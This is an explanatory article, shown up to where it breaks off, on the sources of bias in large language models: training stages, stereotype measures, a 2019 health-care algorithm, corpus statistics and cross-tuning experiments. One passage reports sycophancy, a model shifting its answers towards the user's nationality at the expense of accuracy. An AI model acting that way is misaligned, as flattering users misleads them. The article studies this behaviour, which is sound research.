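# Where AI Biases Come From: Training Data, Post-Training and the Limits of Tracing

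## How a language model is trained, and what counts as a bias and its source

A large language model is a program that, given a stretch of text, assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers train a model in several rounds by adjusting its weights, which are billions of internal numbers. The rounds differ in the material used and in the outputs that are rewarded. A bias here means a systematic tilt in the model's outputs towards or against a group, a position or a kind of answer, when the task gives no reason for the tilt.

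People who worry about these biases often argue that pretraining, the first and largest round of training, absorbs the biases already in human writing. Post-training, the later rounds that turn the raw model into an assistant, can in their view add other biases, which are hard to trace to a cause. They conclude that someone has to keep measuring models after release.

The first step is close to conventional wisdom. British officials open *AI Insights*, a guidance page last updated in March 2026, by warning that models inherit and amplify the biases in human-generated training data. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, call this the general assumption among researchers but argue against it for national bias. The British officials also accept the third step, since they treat bias as a continuous operational concern, but they do not rely on the second. Metaxa and Engler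 (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, also accept the third step without relying on the second. Their case rests largely on how often models and the products around them change. Monitoring might therefore be worthwhile even if every bias had a known cause.

### The stages of training

Most developers keep their training methods private, but the Olmo project at the Allen Institute for AI publishes its own. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a family of models. The project also released the data and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The models have 7 and 32 billion weights, which is small next to the leading commercial models, but their training stages follow broadly the usual order.

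In pretraining, software cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and at each position the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training then adjusts the weights to make the token that did come next more probable, by minimizing the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole corpus. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens from web crawls, academic PDFs and similar sources. The objective depends only on which tokens follow which, not on whether a sentence is fair. People still select and edit the text before the model sees it. The Olmo team removed duplicates, set the proportions of the sources and repeated the text it rated as higher quality.

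Mid-training keeps the same objective but changes the data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous generation, describes it as specialized data introduced late in pretraining. For Olmo 3, the developers used 100 billion tokens chosen to improve code, mathematics and question answering, and deliberately mixed in instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later stages. They then used another 50 or 100 billion tokens to accustom it to long documents. The result is the base model. With a mixture like this one, a base model is not quite a record of what the web contains, though people often treat it as one. Bladon and Bent encountered this problem with GLM 4, a Chinese model whose published "base" version behaved unlike the other six they tested. They could not establish whether it had already been trained on instruction-style data, so they reported it separately.

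Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The model trains on prompts paired with answers to imitate. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the loss is usually computed only on the answer. Unlike the earlier training text, these answers were written or selected for this purpose, often by another model. For example, the SFT data for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 includes synthetic examples with long chains of thought.

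Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a person or a model has marked as better. There are two common ways to learn from the pairs:

- With a reward model, developers first train a separate network to give each answer a score r, such that the probability of A beating B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). The language model then writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the weights towards higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting point.
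- Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate network. It pushes up the quantity log[p(chosen)/p₀(chosen)] − log[p(rejected)/p₀(rejected)], where p is the probability under the model in training and p₀ the probability under a frozen copy from before the stage. The Olmo team used this method.

Either way the model moves towards whatever the markers systematically chose, including tastes they never meant to pass on.

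In the last stage, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, developers supply problems whose solutions a program can verify, such as a sum with a known result or a function that must pass tests. The model attempts the problems, the program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This stage doesn't need marked pairs or example answers to imitate. The Olmo team also applied the approach to general chat, where a program can't look up whether an answer is right.

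Training and evaluating the 32-billion-weight reasoning model took roughly 56 days, with about 47 for base training and about 9 for post-training, including repeated runs at different settings. These times don't measure how much each stage influenced the model, because fine-tuning on a small set of well-chosen answers can change how a model talks far out of proportion to its share of the computing.

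A finished chatbot includes more than the trained model. Metaxa and Engler point to system prompts (standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the conversation) and to filters on inputs and outputs. Both can skew answers without any training, and the cause of that skew is outside the model's weights.

### Four kinds of bias

The British officials define bias as the systematic favouring of certain groups, perspectives or outcomes. This definition is broad, and researchers who disagree about where biases come from have often measured different things.

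Social stereotypes are the most familiar kind of bias. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" instead of "lazy", and compares the probabilities that the model gives to each. A score above 0.5 across many pairs means that the model gives the stereotyped version the higher probability more often than not.

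A model with a political or national slant favours one side in its answers. In one of Bladon and Bent's scenarios, a military aircraft from one country enters another's airspace and the second country shoots it down. The model must choose which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which acted less justifiably. The researchers also swap the countries' roles, so a model that always judges against the intruder should show no overall preference for either country. They report the result in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, where zero means no preference. The assistant version of Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored +2.91 in China's favour, or odds of about 18 to 1.

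A model can also reproduce errors of human reasoning. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, give the example of a model that prefers a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate", although the two rates are equivalent. Psychologists call this a framing effect. The researchers also test for anchoring by asking the model how much of a budget to allocate, with and without first asking whether the figure should exceed 74%, and checking whether this arbitrary number raises the answer.

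Another kind of bias is in how a model treats the user. The best-known example is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tests for a version of it by adding a line about the user's nationality to questions on international conflicts. The largest effect was in Qwen3.5-397B, where 21% of answer pairs shifted towards the user's country and 9% shifted away from it. For the other models, the net shift was too small to distinguish from chance. Adding the nationality line changed most answers, but in no particular direction, so those changes are noise or tailoring rather than flattery.

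Some of these tilts are easier to call unjustified than others. The survival and mortality figures are logically equivalent, so any difference in the answers is an error. Sentence pairs are harder to judge, since a model may give "lazy" a higher probability partly because the word is more common. Yahia and colleagues adjust for word frequency when they compare model bias with the pretraining text. Political tilts are the hardest to judge. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which training a model to be truthful made it lean left, and anyone who counts that lean as a bias has to explain what the neutral answer would have been.

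### What it means to find the source

The source of a bias is whatever would have to change in training for the bias to change, so asking where a bias comes from is a counterfactual question. Kusner and Loftus give the general form of such questions in a 2020 comment for *Nature*, reprinted in Responsible Data Science's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, as "Had the past been different, would the present or future have changed?"

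Under this definition, one bias can have two sources. Suppose the pretraining text links a nationality with laziness, and fine-tuning teaches the model to offer blunt opinions about people. The model then calls people of that nationality lazy, and removing either cause would stop it. In such a case, there is no fact about which stage is the true source, and some of the disagreement over whether bias comes from pretraining or post-training may be of this kind.

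A cure for a bias is also different from its source. According to *AI Insights*, developers can markedly lower bias scores by fine-tuning a model on some 30,000 examples from groups that the original data neglected. That would hold even if fine-tuning had played no part in creating the bias, so the counterfactual has to concern something already in the training, not an added remedy. Inferring a cure from a source needs care too. Yahia and colleagues argue that because stereotypes appear early in pretraining and remain stable afterwards, effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. Perhaps it does, but ordinary post-training mostly aims at other things, so its failure to remove stereotypes is weak evidence about what a targeted effort could do.

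Itzhak and colleagues tested directly whether biases come from pretraining or from instruction data. They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each on its own instruction data and on the other's, which gives four combinations. If models fine-tuned on the same instruction data share a bias, the data is its source; if models with the same base share it whatever the instruction data, the source lies in pretraining. They ran each combination with three random seeds, the numbers that fix such things as the order of the training examples, because two runs on identical data can still produce different models. They dismissed the more obvious experiment, pretraining the same model on different corpora, as costly and unrealistic. Outsiders can repeat a fine-tuning run fairly cheaply, but few can repeat a pretraining run, so claims about how different pretraining would have changed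 a model tend to rest on indirect evidence.

Without such a test, researchers can easily attribute an effect to the wrong stage. Ettinger and colleagues describe an example from capabilities research in which reinforcement learning can raise scores as much with spurious rewards as with correct ones when the mid-training data already contains the test questions. Someone who looked only at the reinforcement learning stage would have attributed the gain to the reward signal.

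Researchers can trace a bias to a training stage, to a particular dataset or reward signal, or to individual training examples. They find the stage by comparing checkpoints, which can show that the bias appeared during preference training, for example. They find the dataset or reward signal by changing one component, such as leaving one website out of the corpus or replacing the reward model, and checking whether the bias shrinks. Tracing a bias to individual documents or preference pairs relies on estimates of what retraining would have done, because nobody can retrain a model once for each of billions of documents. Tracing can succeed at one level and fail at the next, so a claim that a bias is "hard to trace" is unclear unless it specifies the level.

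### Two meanings of "training data"

When Meta released its Llama 4 model in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left on contested topics. It blamed "the types of training data available on the internet", as 404 Media's *Facebook pushes its Llama 4 AI model to the right* reported. Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) also attributed much of the bias to training data, particularly the amount of American English in it, but reported that experts found the reality more complex. "Data" here means only the pretraining text. Bladon and Bent use the word in the same sense in their title, which contrasts "the humans" with "the data".

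But post-training also uses data, including the answers in SFT and the preference labels. In the broad sense of "training data", which covers these too, Bladon and Bent's finding that national slants arise in post-training is compatible with the claim that training data causes bias, because the humans they have in mind act largely by writing and choosing data. The broad sense also includes text written by models. When a model learns from another model's answers, as Olmo 3 did in part, a bias may originate in the other model's training, which a search of the web corpus would not cover.

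Whether a developer blames a bias on internet text or on preference labels is more than a question of wording, because the developer collected the text but commissioned the labels. *AI Insights* leans toward the first explanation. It lists corpora, collection methods, model architecture and language itself as sources of bias, and mentions training on human feedback only later, as a remedy.

### Data and objective: the health-care algorithm of 2019

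Even the broad sense leaves out the target, which training also needs. The classic demonstration is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which examined a commercial product that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. By industry estimates, tools of its type covered about 200 million people a year. The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, with race excluded, to produce a risk score for the next. Patients above the 97th percentile entered the programme automatically.

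At that threshold Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers could see why because they had access to the algorithm's inputs and objective as well as its scores, which is rare. The algorithm predicted medical spending as a stand-in for medical need, and it predicted spending about equally well for both groups. But Black patients received less care, so they cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The algorithm therefore underestimated Black patients' need relative to White patients'.

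The team then trained new predictors in the same way on the same patients, changing only the label, which is the quantity to predict. When the label was the number of active chronic conditions, 26.7% of the highest-risk group was Black, compared with 14.1% when it was total cost. The manufacturer confirmed the original problem on its own national data. A new label that combined health with cost then cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%, with no other changes to the system.

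The researchers gave two accounts of whether this bias was in the data. Nine months before the *Science* paper, they wrote in the extended abstract *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019) that the root cause was the objective function, not the prediction procedure or the underlying data. In the discussion section of the *Science* paper, they wrote that the remedy was to change "the data we feed the algorithm", by which they meant the labels. Others have since adopted the second account. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* cites the case as proof that training data can itself be a source of bias. The counterfactual definition gives the same result under both accounts, because in each the choice of cost as the label had to change.

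Preference labels create the same problem for language models. A rater's mark is both data and the target, and it stands in for the quality of an answer much as cost stood in for need. If raters reward agreement over accuracy, collecting more of their marks will not help, just as more insurance claims would not have helped the hospitals.

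## How pretraining turns patterns in text into biases

In the health-care case, the bias began when the developers used cost as a proxy for need. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict its actual target, the next token of the text, so no such proxy is involved. The model can do this task perfectly and still be biased if the text is skewed.

### Why prediction reproduces associations

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) uses the prompt "The nurse said that" to illustrate a simple measure of gender bias, the ratio between the probabilities of a stereotypical continuation (say, "she") and an anti-stereotypical one ("he"). A ratio of 1 means no bias. Suppose that wherever this phrase occurs in the training text, "she" follows in 70% of cases and "he" in 30%, and ignore all other words. If the model gives "she" a probability of q, its average loss in bits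 is

−0.7 log₂ q − 0.3 log₂(1 − q)

An even-handed model, with q = 0.5, has a loss of 1 bit. The loss falls to 0.88 bits at q = 0.7 and rises to 1.10 at q = 0.9. It is lowest at exactly 0.7, the share in the text. The same holds for any number of possible words, because the average loss equals the entropy of the text, which training can't change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the text and is zero only when the two match. Training therefore pushes the model toward the proportions in the text, and away from both an even split and an exaggerated one.

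This formula does not distinguish a stereotype from a fact or a rule of grammar. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) makes the same point about BERT, an older kind of model that fills in missing words. That task depends on which words occur together, so a model that gets good at it also picks up the stereotypes. The view goes back at least to a 2017 article in *Science* by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They measured bias in word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words, by how close one word's numbers were to another's. In 2023 Feng and colleagues traced political biases from pretraining data to language models and then to the tasks people use them for.

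The argument determines the best probabilities only for phrases that occur often enough in the training text to have frequencies. Most prompts never occur there, so the model has to extend patterns from similar passages, and the loss alone doesn't determine which passages count as similar.

### Pointwise mutual information

To put a number on how strongly a corpus links two words, researchers often use pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often the words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

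PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v)) ]

A PMI of zero means that two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and each additional point doubles that rate. For example, suppose a corpus is divided into 1,000,000 windows of text, with "nurse" in 1,000 of them, "she" in 100,000 and "he" in 150,000. If the words were independent, "nurse" and "she" would appear together in about 100 windows. If they actually appear together in 300, three times as many, their PMI is log₂ 3, or about 1.58. "Nurse" and "he" would appear together in about 150 windows by chance. If they appear together in only 100, their PMI is log₂(100/150), or about −0.58.

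The gap between the two PMIs is 2.17, which means that "nurse" raises the odds of "she" over "he" by a factor of 4.5. But in the windows that contain "nurse", "she" outnumbers "he" by only 3 to 1, because "he" is more common overall. PMI corrects for this difference in overall frequency, but the training loss doesn't, so a model that predicts well will reflect it.

This matters for a result that at first seems to contradict this account. In *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) computed the same gap for words in the Pile, a public pretraining corpus, and picked 500 words with a gap close to zero. They had ChatGPT write sentences around these words, removed any that contained a strongly gendered word, and made a "he" and a "she" version of each of the rest. They also filtered two older benchmarks in the same way. A model passed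 on a pair if it gave neither version more than 1.65 times the probability of the other. The 28 models passed on only 9% to 41% of the pairs. For "We appreciate that he's here", 22 of the 28 gave the male version the higher probability.

Belem and colleagues conclude that the bias doesn't come solely from gender-related words, which seems right. They also expected a model that had learned the distribution of its corpus to show no skew on such sentences, but that doesn't follow, because a word with a gap of zero leaves the odds of "he" versus "she" at the base rate. If "he" outnumbers "she" by more than 1.65 to 1 in comparable contexts, a model that matches the text perfectly will fail this test. The base rate could explain the consistent lean towards male sentences on the two older benchmarks, but not a lean towards "she".

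### How output becomes more skewed than the text

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and a separate decoding rule picks one. When the training text uses "she" 70% of the time in some context, a model that matches the text exactly gives "she" a probability of 70%. If the decoding rule samples in proportion to the probabilities, it picks "she" about 70 times in 100. If it always takes the most likely token, it picks "she" every time, which makes the output far more skewed than the text.

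Developers often use rules that fall between these extremes. Temperature sampling raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 0.7 turns a 70/30 split into about 77/23. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a chosen share. With a share of 90%, it leaves a 70/30 split unchanged but turns 95/5 into 100/0. This added skew arises after training, and changing the decoding rule would remove it.

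A similar step occurs when researchers score bias. The score that Yahia and colleagues use counts a sentence pair as stereotyped if the model gives the stereotyped version even a slightly higher probability. If a corpus favoured the stereotyped version of every pair by 51 to 49 and the model reproduced those proportions, it would score 1.0, the maximum. The score therefore measures how often a model favours the stereotype but not how strongly.

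In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) looked for amplification in the first OLMo 7B, which the Allen Institute trained on Dolma, a corpus of about three trillion tokens. For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved a sample of 100,000 documents and counted gendered words in the sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones, led by "homemaker" at 84.8%. The corpus already underrepresented women relative to the American workforce.

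They then had the model continue prompts such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] ...", 50 times for each combination of occupation, prompt and decoding rule. Their score is the average distance from an even split between the sexes. It was 0.25 in the corpus, a typical split of 75/25, and 0.35 in the base model's output, or 85/15.

Decoding doesn't explain the amplification here. Thaler and colleagues compared plain sampling with sampling at a temperature of 0.7 and with two rules that cut off unlikely tokens. The amplification appeared under all of them, including plain sampling, which should add no skew of its own. The choice of rule and prompt type accounted for less than 3% of the variation in the share of women. They didn't try always taking the most likely token, so their data don't test the argument that doing so turns a 70/30 split into 100/0.

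Some of the rise from 0.25 to 0.35 may come from how the pronouns were counted. In the corpus, a "he" in the same sentence as "nurse" may well refer to the patient, and such pronouns weaken the measured association. A continuation about one nurse's typical day mostly has pronouns that refer to the nurse. The researchers also discarded every continuation that mixed male and female words, but didn't filter the corpus this way. The two figures are therefore not directly comparable, and it's hard to say how much of the rise would remain if both were measured the same way.

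The bias that grew was also mostly a default to men, and only partly stereotypes. In farming, fishing and forestry, the share of women was 15.7 percentage points lower in the output than in the corpus. Among doctors, nurses and other health practitioners, the distance from an even split more than doubled, from 0.09 to 0.20, again because there were fewer women in the output. In personal care, which the corpus links with women, the output was closer to an even split than the corpus was. Cleaning did shift towards women, by 2.7 points.

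### When the biases appear

Yahia and colleagues tracked how stereotypes developed during training, using over 780 checkpoints from several families of models. They tested the checkpoints on CrowS-Pairs, which has 1,677 sentence pairs covering ten kinds of bias, and StereoSet, which has 2,106 items covering four. In OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion weights, the bias scores rose most steeply within the first 130,000 steps, or 6.82% of pretraining, and then flattened.

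Much of the rise came before the 6.82% mark. The Allen Institute released a short run from the same starting weights, saved every 1,000 steps. Its CrowS-Pairs score rose from 0.46 before any training to 0.55 by step 6,000 and 0.58 by step 20,000, while the finished base model scored 0.59. The percentage is also specific to this model, which was pretrained on four trillion tokens. The first 6.82% is roughly 270 billion tokens, almost as much text as the older Pythia models were trained on in total. Pythia 1B rose from 0.44 to 0.52 in its first 4,000 steps, or about 8 billion tokens, and finished at 0.56.

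The untrained network scored 0.46 rather than 0.50, and only 0.21 on pairs about religion, even though it had seen no text from which to learn a bias. It gave every token about the same probability, so it favoured whichever sentence the software had split into fewer tokens for its length. The change from the starting score is therefore more informative than the distance from 0.50. By step 20,000 the religion score had doubled to 0.41, which would still make the model anti-stereotyped on the usual reading.

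The biases rose alongside general language ability. Yahia and colleagues found that, across checkpoints, bias scores correlated with performance on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, at 0.89 to 0.96 for CrowS-Pairs and 0.80 to 0.91 for StereoSet. Any two quantities that climb early and then level off will correlate, so these figures are weaker evidence of a link than they appear.

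Comparing sentence pairs within a single checkpoint is more informative. For the pair about Italians, the researchers calculated the PMI of "Italy" and "lazy" in the model's pretraining corpus, counting two words as co-occurring if they were within 40 words of each other, and subtracted the PMI of "Italy" and "diligent". They then tested whether the model tended to favour the stereotype on pairs with larger differences, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. There was no correlation at the start of training. From step 2,000 onwards, the correlation was positive and statistically significant for both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B on both sets of sentences, and in OLMo it stayed fairly stable through the rest of pretraining. It also held for most kinds of bias when tested separately.

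The researchers conjecture that stereotypes are themselves frequent patterns of co-occurrence, so a model picks them up from the same signal it uses to learn fluent writing. The timing and the correlation with the corpus are both consistent with this explanation.

### From correlation to cause

A correlation between a model's bias and its training corpus doesn't show which feature of the corpus causes the bias. Documents that put "nurse" near "she" tend to portray nurses as women in other ways too, and the model may be learning from those. Two words can also appear near each other in text that never states how they are related. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of documents that contain both "Paris" and "France" but never mention that Paris is the capital of France. To find out whether a pattern in the text causes a bias, researchers have to change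 the pattern and retrain the model.

*Pythia* (2023) reports an experiment of this kind. The researchers repeated the last 7% of training, or 21 billion tokens, from a saved checkpoint, using the same data but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. In another version, they did this for the last 21%. Measured gender bias fell at all four model sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and most clearly in the larger models, which had more bias to begin with. The largest model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. Since nothing else differed between the runs, the pronouns must have caused the change.

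The swap made "she" more common everywhere, so the experiment shows the effect of pronoun frequency in general and doesn't isolate the link between, say, "nurse" and "she". Yahia and colleagues' scores level off after the first few per cent of pretraining, yet an edit confined to the last 7% could still reverse a bias. The plateau probably means only that the statistics of the text stay much the same from then on, not that the bias can no longer change. If so, a developer who wants to intervene during pretraining doesn't have to do it at the beginning.

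Nadkarni and colleagues made a narrower edit. Their method is to return to a saved checkpoint, find the documents in the next batch of training data that seem relevant to a behaviour, alter them, retrain on the altered batch and compare the result with the original model. For gender bias, they swapped the pronouns only in documents that mentioned the professions under test. Their results add to the earlier correlational work, but they conclude that co-occurrence and the other current ways of finding relevant documents do not fully explain a model's biases. They point out that a bias can have more than one cause. On this evidence, co-occurrence is one cause, and some of the others are presumably in documents that a search for particular words won't find.

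### How much control the choice of data gives

Itzhak and colleagues ruled out pretraining the same model on different corpora, but the DataDecide project did this at a modest scale, and Yahia and colleagues measured bias in 25 of its models. Each model has about a billion weights and was trained on 100 billion tokens, and only the data recipe varies. Interpreting the differences in bias requires knowing how much two runs on the same data would differ.

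The researchers compared ten Pythia models with 410 million weights that differed only in their random seed, which here also set the starting weights. Overall bias scores varied little between models, with a standard deviation of 1.21 percentage points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 on StereoSet. Scores for individual kinds of bias varied more. The score for physical appearance, for example, ranged from 45.83% to 65.28%.

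That last figure comes from only 72 sentence pairs, so the spread amounts to 14 pairs. If each pair were an independent toss of a coin weighted at the average score of 57%, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 5.8 points, and the observed one was 5.9. This is a good reason to distrust scores for small categories, but it doesn't show that bias about appearance is especially sensitive to the seed. A developer also couldn't simply pick the least biased seed, because seed 3 came closest to 50% on CrowS-Pairs and seed 4 came closest on StereoSet.

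An overall score near 50% can also be misleading, because it can average very different scores across categories. These ten models averaged 51.3% on CrowS-Pairs, close to the neutral score of 50%, but they averaged 72% for disability and 38% for religion.

Across the 25 recipes, the standard deviation of the scores was 1.77 points on CrowS-Pairs and 1.14 on StereoSet. This is not much more than the variation between seeds, though the comparison is rough because the models differ in size. Removing Reddit from Dolma 1.7 brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but raised the race score on one test and lowered it on the other. Quality filtering had similarly inconsistent effects. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a classifier rated best raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for one corpus (Falcon with added web text) and lowered it by 1.85 for another (DCLM-Baseline),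 while the StereoSet score rose for both.

Yahia and colleagues describe the results of mixing two corpora, DCLM-Baseline and Dolma 1.7, as non-monotonic, meaning that the bias score doesn't steadily rise or fall as the proportions change. The table gives their scores.

| Share of DCLM-Baseline | CrowS-Pairs (%) | StereoSet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.17 | 60.97 |
| 25% | 57.66 | 61.82 |
| 50% | 58.56 | 61.40 |
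| 75% | 58.62 | 63.49 |
| 100% | 59.15 | 61.92 |

The description fits StereoSet, where the 75% mixture is more biased than either corpus alone, but on CrowS-Pairs the score rises at every step. The researchers scored only one training run of each recipe, and the 95% intervals extend about two points either side of each score, so the ups and downs on StereoSet may be noise.

One recipe made a difference too large to be explained by the choice of test sentences. When developers filtered DCLM-Baseline with a classifier for educational text, the CrowS-Pairs score fell from 59.15% to 55.40% if they kept the top 10% of documents and to 52.00% if they kept the top 3%. The intervals for the unfiltered corpus and the 3% version don't overlap. StereoSet scores also fell, but only by about two points. Confirming the effect would require runs with other seeds, but the choice of data may give more control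 over bias than the inconsistent results for Reddit and general quality filtering suggest.

These experiments change the training data directly, which makes them better evidence of cause than a correlation, but the changes are very coarse. Removing Reddit takes away a style of argument and a range of topics along with any stereotypes, so a change in the score can't be attributed specifically to the stereotypes. No recipe removed the common associations from the text. All 25 models scored above 59% on StereoSet, as expected if those associations are common across English writing rather than confined to one website. The small differences between recipes are therefore poor evidence against the corpus as the cause. They mainly show that the usual ways of selecting data leave most of the pattern in place.

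### The same text in different learners

The next-token argument treats the model as a device that copies frequencies. The closest real example is an n-gram model, which counts how often each word followed the previous n − 1 words in the corpus and turns those counts into probabilities. In *From n-gram to Attention*, Kabir, Tahsin and Ananiadou (2025) trained 81 n-gram models and 162 small transformers (the type of neural network behind today's chatbots) on Wikipedia snapshots from 2018, 2020 and 2024.

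Even an n-gram model's bias score depends on more than its training text. The model also needs a smoothing rule, which reserves some probability for sequences that never occurred in that text. With the simplest rule, models that used one preceding word as context scored 0.51 on CrowS-Pairs, and models that used five scored 0.26. With a more refined rule, Kneser–Ney smoothing, the scores were 0.50 and 0.49. Few six-word sequences from the test are likely to occur in the Wikipedia corpus, so the 0.26 probably reflects the smoothing rule rather than an abundance of counter-stereotypes in Wikipedia. This is a crude version of the gap in the next-token argument, because something other than frequencies has to determine a model's predictions for text it has never seen.

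Kabir and colleagues also mixed in up to 1,000 stereotyped sentences written by GPT-4o, at most 0.07% of the training data. The n-gram scores rose by 1% at most. The small transformers' average score rose from 0.43 to 0.52, which suggests that a neural network generalizes a pattern well beyond the exact words in which it occurred. But when the researchers repeated the test with somewhat larger transformers, of 12 to 14 million weights, the average fell from 0.51 to 0.49. They take this as a sign that larger models are more robust, which fits awkwardly with their conclusion that training data plays the dominant role in all the models.

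Their evidence on the age of the data is also confounded by sentence length. One set of transformers scored 0.34 on the 2018 Wikipedia and 0.47 on the 2020 version, but the average sentence in the training sample had also grown from 22 words to 29. All of these networks are tiny by current standards. The n-gram results are a sounder guide because one can see exactly how the rule turns the counts into a score.

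*Seq vs Seq* (2025) compares models trained on the same text but on different tasks. Some predicted the next word, and others filled in masked words. In sentences about people in various occupations, the fill-in models chose gender-neutral pronouns far more often. Both kinds showed a strong male bias, slightly stronger in the next-word models. However, the test differed slightly between them, because the fill-in models predicted the pronoun directly, while for the next-word models the researchers took whichever complete sentence had the higher probability. If the difference in bias is real, the training task is a source of bias in the same sense as the text, since changing either would change the result.

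## Whether biases from pretraining survive post-training

Most people interact with an assistant rather than a base model. Any stage of the assistant's post-training could have weakened a stereotype learned in pretraining, or merely kept it out of the answers.

### Cross-tuning

The most direct test is by Itzhak and colleagues, who swapped the instruction datasets of two base models, a method they call cross-tuning. OLMo-7B was originally fine-tuned on Tulu 2, a set of conversations between users and an assistant, and Google's T5-11B on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks in question-and-answer form. The researchers picked this pair because the original fine-tuned versions leaned in opposite directions on some biases. On one test of belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by how believable its conclusion is, the T5 version scored +0.50 and the OLMo version −0.32, on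 a scale from −1 to 1. With a gap that wide, swapping the datasets can show whether the direction of the bias comes from the base model or the instruction data.

The researchers fine-tuned two base models on each of two datasets, using three random seeds, which gave 12 models. They tested each model for 32 cognitive biases, mostly with 1,000 test cases per bias. Each case compares a model's answers to two versions of a prompt, as in the anchoring test with the 74% figure. A model's 32 scores form a vector, or a point in 32-dimensional space, and models with similar biases lie close together.

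The researchers then grouped the points by base model, grouped them again by instruction data, and compared the two groupings. One of their measures is the silhouette score. If a is a model's average distance to the others in its group, and b its average distance to those in the other group, its silhouette is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

The average over all models is 1 for tight, distant groups and about 0 for groups that overlap completely. Grouping by base model gave 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. An algorithm that looked for two groups without labels also reached 0.104, and its groups nearly matched the base models. To test whether chance could explain the results, the researchers shuffled the labels 100 times. Grouping by base model beat 95% of the shuffles, but grouping by instruction data did not.

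So the base model mattered more, but 0.104 is a low score. Models with different bases were on average only 12% further apart than models with the same base. When the researchers scored each test scenario separately, giving about 6,000 scores per model, the results for the two groupings were closer, at 0.066 and 0.034, and both were better than chance. The results also varied by bias, as these averages over three seeds show.

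| Bias | OLMo + Tulu 2 | OLMo + Flan | T5 + Tulu 2 | T5 + Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias (valid arguments) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Hindsight bias | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The first three biases follow the base model closely. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, follows the instruction data. All six models trained on Tulu 2 had a positive score, and five of the six trained on Flan had a negative one. These rows are the clearest cases in either direction, and many of the other biases were too noisy to assign to either source. It is fair to say that biases come from pretraining on average, but the average is a poor guide to any particular bias.

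Itzhak and colleagues repeated the analysis on six models that other groups had built by fine-tuning Llama 2 or Mistral on either Tulu 2 or ShareGPT, a set of conversations shared by ChatGPT users. The silhouette score was 0.096 when the models were grouped by base model and 0.014 when they were grouped by instruction data. This agrees with the main result, but a sample this small could hardly pass the 95% test. Six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the best split would turn up in about a tenth of random shuffles.

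The main experiment's design also limited how much instruction data could change the models' biases. To save compute, the researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a compact correction to them, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The resulting models kept at least 85% of the usual gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but the biases didn't carry over as well. Google's fully fine-tuned Flan-T5 scored 0.90 for in-group bias and 0.86 for status-quo bias, while the three low-rank copies averaged 0.19 on both. Full fine-tuning may well add more bias than this set-up could reveal. The Llama 2 and Mistral results partly address this concern, since those models' developers fine-tuned all the weights.

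These models are all several generations old, and the experiment varied only the supervised fine-tuning data, with no preference training. OLMo and T5 also differ in size, architecture and training task as well as training text, so "pretraining" here means everything about the base model. We can't learn much about social stereotypes from the result, because the average score on the benchmark's stereotyping test was between −0.06 and 0.02 in all four combinations, which counts as zero under the researchers' own threshold. The result also may not extend to other kinds of bias, such as the national slants that Bladon and Bent trace to post-training.

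### Latent and observed bias

The base models showed almost none of these biases. On the belief test, the base versions of OLMo and T5 scored 0.04 and −0.03, while the finished models scored −0.32 and +0.50. It seems odd to call pretraining the main source of biases that the pretrained models barely show.

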